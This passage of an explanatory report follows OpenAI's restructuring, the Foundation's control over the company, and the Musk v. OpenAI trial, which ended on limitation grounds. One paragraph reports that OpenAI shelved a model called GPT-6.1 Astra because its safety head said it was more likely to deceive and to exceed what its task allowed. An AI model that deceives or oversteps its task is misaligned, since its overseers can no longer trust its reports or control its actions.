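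*Not for Private Gain* treats the profits above the caps and the ownership of AGI as separate safeguards. The distinction matters because the 2019 structure preserved part of the proposal's ownership term. The company could sell what it built before AGI, but Altman told Congress in May 2023 that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies. That reservation ended in 2025. Microsoft's access now covers AGI models, and the Foundation can use the technology without owning it.

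OpenAI's best defence is that the foundation's ownership was always a means to an end. It can cite the free version of ChatGPT, which reaches far more people than a foundation with ten researchers could have, and the Foundation's stake, which gives it a share of the proceeds. Both fit the looser promise that everyone should benefit, but they are not what Altman proposed in June 2015, and by the wording of that email OpenAI has abandoned the ownership term. How much this matters in practice depends on how much control the Foundation has over the company, because with enough control it could still decide how the company uses AGI.

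### Whether OpenAI had to remove the caps

OpenAI has a strong case that donations would not have been enough. The nonprofit raised a total of $130.5 million. In September 2017, according to Zilis's report to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman also mentioned a possible $100 million from "Holden", presumably the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Even the highest of these figures was far below $10 billion.

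This explains why OpenAI took investors in 2019, but not why it later removed the limits on their returns. It had raised billions from Microsoft under the caps, and in March 2025 it closed a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation, which NBC San Diego called the largest private technology funding on record. OpenAI says investors provided this money on the understanding that the caps would be removed. Its lawyers wrote in the letter to California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made near-term changes a condition. OpenAI had disclosed in an earlier court filing that some investors could take their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

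These terms are good evidence that investors wanted ordinary shares, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have negotiated a compromise, such as higher caps. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold cap would have cost an investor who bought in at a $300 billion valuation nothing until OpenAI was worth $3 trillion. OpenAI's lawyers did not name the investors who declined, give the amounts, or say whether OpenAI had offered them a compromise.

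OpenAI's claims of necessity also warrant some caution. In December 2024 it presented ending the nonprofit's control as part of what it needed to attract capital. The open letter's signatories replied that issuing simpler shares did not obviously require this, and they were right, because OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control and still completed the restructuring.

The two sides also disagree about what the money was for. OpenAI argued that it had to keep up with companies such as Google, which planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, or leave AGI to firms with no charitable mission. The signatories answered that winning the race serves humanity only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its competitors, and that the main reason to expect this was the nonprofit's duty to the public. They added that the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious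 project, and to assist it, if that project comes close to AGI first. Altman's first email is closer to OpenAI's position, since he wanted someone to beat Google to AGI. But he also wanted a nonprofit to hold the result, which would have distinguished the winner from Google.

### Whether the Foundation's control binds

The nonprofit's board has used its greatest power, removing the chief executive, once. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman as chief executive and director and took Brockman off the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, most of them threatening to quit, and he returned as chief executive within days. The California petitioners argued that the staff were protecting their financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called this "outrageous" and unsupported, and wrote that the crisis left the nonprofit stronger, with five new independent directors, a tighter conflict-of-interest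 policy and a whistleblower hotline.

Whatever the employees' motives, the board could not enforce its 2023 decision to fire Altman, even though it had full legal control of the company. In the 2017 negotiations, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual. The events of 2023 suggest that Musk was right, at least when almost the whole staff is ready to leave.

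The 2025 structure gives the Foundation less direct authority than the board had then. Not for Private Gain explained in a second letter, in May 2025, why the power to choose a company's directors is weaker than the power to manage it. The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests, whoever appoints them. The Foundation could dismiss directors who favoured profit, but their replacements would have the same legal duty and might reach the same decision. The public could not easily enforce the mission either, because only significant shareholders can sue over it, and no reported Delaware case in more than a decade records one doing so. The campaign mainly proposed writing the priority of the mission into the company's certificate. The October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general secured that priority for safety and security decisions,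 but in other decisions directors still have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

A further weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they would have to overrule. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that critics contrast this with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls a drug company and has a fully independent board. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has objected that OpenAI's special voting shares would protect its managers from "any meaningful accountability". Ordinary shareholders cannot replace the company's directors on their own, so hardly anyone else can hold the managers to account if the Foundation does not.

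The most prominent safety decision since the restructuring came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed what its task allowed. It is unclear whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, had any part in the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part.

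The decision supports OpenAI's claim that it still follows its purpose, because OpenAI gave up a planned release for safety reasons. But it shows little about the Foundation's control, because a veto is tested only when the company wants to release a model and the committee does not, and there is no public record of such a case. Jackson also objected that no private company should decide whether to release a potentially dangerous model. That objection also applies to the 2015 proposal, under which Altman, Musk and three other private individuals would have made that decision.

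## What the trial decided and left undecided

Musk spent more than two years asking courts to rule that OpenAI had broken its founding promises, but no court decided whether it had. He sued in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The federal court later counted back from the August date to determine whether he had brought his claims in time.

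### From the complaint to a trial date

The federal case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. By November 2024, Musk, Zilis and Musk's AI company xAI were making 26 claims, including breach of charitable trust and several antitrust violations. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the trial. At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer said the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". She replied that it was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake", Fortune (2025) reported. Six days after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. The judge later said the bid undermined his claim that a conversion would do irreparable harm.

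The judge refused the injunction on 4 March, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had submitted messages as proof that he donated on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. The earliest she listed was Altman's email of 24 June 2015, with Musk's reply "Agree on all". Her list did not include the email of 25 May. Apart from these messages, she wrote, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". She found the messages "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of winning on this claim a "toss-up", which is too low for an injunction.

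The order was still a warning to OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the public suffers "significant and irreparable harm" when its money, in the form of tax deductions for donors, pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took her to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). She offered an early trial on that claim. In April she scheduled it for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, 2025).

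### What Musk had to prove

OpenAI and Microsoft then asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the facts are not in real dispute. On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request in full but dismissed two of the three claims against Microsoft. Her reasoning appears in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Two fraud claims against OpenAI survived the ruling but did not go to trial. By late April, according to Fortune (2026), the only claims left against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk was also still suing Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of duty.

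To create a charitable trust, a donor must intend to create one, hand over property and have a charitable purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were general. Musk said he gave on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found a genuine dispute about whether he had attached those terms. She rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor's terms must go beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though the hospital would do that research anyway.

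OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. He had donated through YC's charitable arm and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose managers own the money and follow the donor's advice on where to send it. His payments into the accounts were "unconditional and irrevocable". Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he could still sue OpenAI over what it did with the money. She relied on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue UCLA for failing to appoint a qualified person to a professorship the donor had funded.

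The June 2015 email could help show what purpose Altman and Musk had in mind when Musk began giving in 2016, but stating a plan in an email does not by itself put a condition on a gift. Altman did not mention a donation that June, and he and Musk changed the plan within months. The email supports Musk's nonprofit term much better than his open-source term, because Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology but left open-sourcing undecided. In January the judge used the emails as background. In setting out the undisputed facts, she quoted what the June email said about the foundation's ownership and the words "someone other than Google", which Altman had used in May.

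To prove unjust enrichment, Musk had to show that OpenAI received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it. His version of the claim relied on an implied agreement with OpenAI, so he could use the same emails as evidence of what the two sides had agreed.

To win against Microsoft, Musk had to show that it knew OpenAI was breaching a duty and substantially helped it do so. Microsoft had no part in the 2015 emails, so Musk relied on Microsoft's own correspondence. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort "so that they could then go build a closed, for profit thing". As evidence against Musk's claim, OpenAI had disclosed no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption, and it had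 assured Microsoft in their contracts that it was breaking no obligation to anyone.

### The founding record at trial

The trial began on 27 April 2026 with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind the judge. In his opening statement, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt answered that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

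Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April, and described the founders' idea of OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to Google's DeepMind. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes how his side used the messages of autumn 2015. Altman had asked for $30 million over five years, and Musk's lawyers argued that Musk's reply, which warned about "the wrong direction", made his gifts conditional on a specific nonprofit mission. The reply shows that he cared about governance, but he did not say in it what the right direction was.

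A later email would help Musk more if Altman wrote it, because it would be close to a promise to a donor he was asking for money. Law360 reports that Altman told Musk in the email that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. But Field's list of the trial exhibits attributes the "pure play" email to Musk. If Field's list is correct, the email shows what Musk expected but not that Altman agreed.

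MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* reports that both sides filed written arguments on whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" the donations. It is unclear whether any lawyer questioned a witness about Altman's email of 25 May.

Altman testified on 12 May. He and Brockman argued that Musk was suing to hold back a competitor and resented failing to gain control of OpenAI. Their lawyers said his donations were not specific enough to create a trust. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never complained to him that its investments broke any commitment.

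Molo answered with evidence of private gain. Brockman held a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion. Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies such as the energy firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. These holdings differ sharply from the June 2015 plan, under which pay would not depend on the lab's work. But a court could treat them as unjust gains only if OpenAI owed Musk a duty.

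The jurors heard little about AI safety, which had been the founders' main reason for choosing a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on it and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about a for-profit AI company while building one of his own.

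### Brockman's private notes

The most damaging evidence about OpenAI's honesty came from Brockman's personal files, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury heard testimony about the files, and FindLaw's copy of the January order quotes them. In September 2017, during the negotiations over control, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That month, he and Altman told Musk or Zilis that they wanted to keep the nonprofit.

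On 6 November Brockman met Sutskever and noted their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He continued, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and wrote that if they formed such a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

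Some of the notes read as if Brockman was warning himself not to make a promise he might break, although he had already assured Musk in September. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. By March, Altman was looking for corporate investors. The judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". They would have mattered most to the fraud claims, which were no longer in the case. They are weaker evidence for the trust claim because Brockman's intentions in late 2017 do not show what terms Musk had attached to his earlier gifts.

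### How much Musk gave and how much he sought

Court documents give two figures for Musk's donations. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk had given an undisputed "$44+ million", and news outlets were still using $44 million at the time of the verdict. In January 2026, with more evidence, she put the total at about $38 million. The later figure is more reliable because she gave the main amounts behind it. Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. He also gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and the rest of the total would cover about five such payments. She did not explain why the two figures differ.

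Musk paid just under $10 million of the rent after he left the board in February 2018. That is about a quarter of everything he gave, and much more than OpenAI suggested when it wrote of "a few more contributions".

Reports differ on how much Musk sought. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) gives up to $134 billion, while a headline that Fortune linked to shortly before the trial gave only "$100 Billion-Plus". In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company, WYSU (2026) reported. OpenAI called these late requests a "legal ambush". According to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, the judge had reserved remedies for a second phase of the trial. Musk lost the first, so the court never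 had to decide on a sum.

### Why the deadline decided the case

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and, under the January ruling, two years to sue for unjust enrichment. Each period started when he discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to discover it. Since he filed in August 2024, the first claim was on time only if he had not discovered the wrong, or had reason to, before August 2021. For the second claim, the cutoff was August 2022.

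| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk starts to suspect that he is "being swindled", by his own later testimony, and stops his quarterly gifts |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the capped-profit company, and Musk does not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends Musk the draft announcement |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
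| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for the trust claim** |
| **August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| October 2022 | Musk texts Altman, "This is a bait and switch" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more |
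| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the federal case |

Musk said he did not understand what had happened until Microsoft's $10 billion deal. In the January proceedings he dated this to 2023, and at trial to late 2022. Either date would have made his claims timely, and the October 2022 text fits his account. But the text shows only that he was angry by then, and he could have had reason to discover the alleged breach years earlier.

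Musk's best argument was that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Yet an OpenAI witness later testified that the company's profit cap was "north of $250 billion". (This is consistent with the $500 billion used in the comparison of caps and shares above, but also with a much lower total.) The limit on Microsoft's returns from its 2023 investment started at $60 billion and rose by 20% a year from 2025, so it would have doubled in about four years. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about that transfer or the details of the cap.

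OpenAI had an answer to much of this. It disclosed in its public 2019 announcement that first-round investors could earn 100 times their money, so Musk could have learned then that they expected a profit. His public comment in September 2020 is even harder to explain. He wrote that a large company had captured OpenAI, and a donor who believes that has good reason to ask what happened to his money. The comment came eleven months before the cut-off for the trust claim. Even if the court had counted back three years from his first lawsuit, in February 2024, the cut-off would have been February 2021, still after his comment.

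OpenAI and Microsoft had a second argument, that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the cut-off.

### The verdict of 18 May

The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with the deadline for suing, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that the trust claim was too late. According to Exlitem, they then followed the form's instructions to skip the questions about individual fault and go to the third question, where they found that the unjust enrichment claim was also too late. That ended their work, so they did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted wrongly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival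 business.

Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed all the claims before the jury, including the one against Microsoft. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." She said substantial evidence supported it.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He is right that the jury did not decide that accusation, but this also means the theft has not been established. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". That criticism is hard to reconcile with her earlier rulings, which sent his case to trial over OpenAI's objections.

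OpenAI had told the jury that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit under his own control, and according to The Decoder, this apparently persuaded them. The verdict does not show whether it did, because jurors only answered yes or no about the deadline for suing and did not say which event should have alerted Musk. The University of Western Australia commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described such a verdict as a statement "about timing, not purpose". Gonzalez Rogers came closest to judging the merits with her "toss-up" remark in March 2025 and her finding in January 2026 that the facts were in genuine dispute.

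### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May. It is unclear whether they had filed it by December 2026. The antitrust claims were still open, and a party can usually appeal only once the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, though Gonzalez Rogers had been sceptical of those claims. OpenAI also has claims against Musk for unfair competition and for interfering with its business.

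According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal on the deadline would be difficult because the date Musk's time ran out is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would probably do better to argue that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when that time began.

Musk has said he is appealing to prevent "a precedent to loot charities". The verdict sets no such precedent, because the jury decided only when one donor should have known enough to sue. The January ruling may matter more to other donors. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can sue a charity for departing from the purpose of a gift, even one made through a donor-advised fund. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but future donors can cite it if they sue in time.
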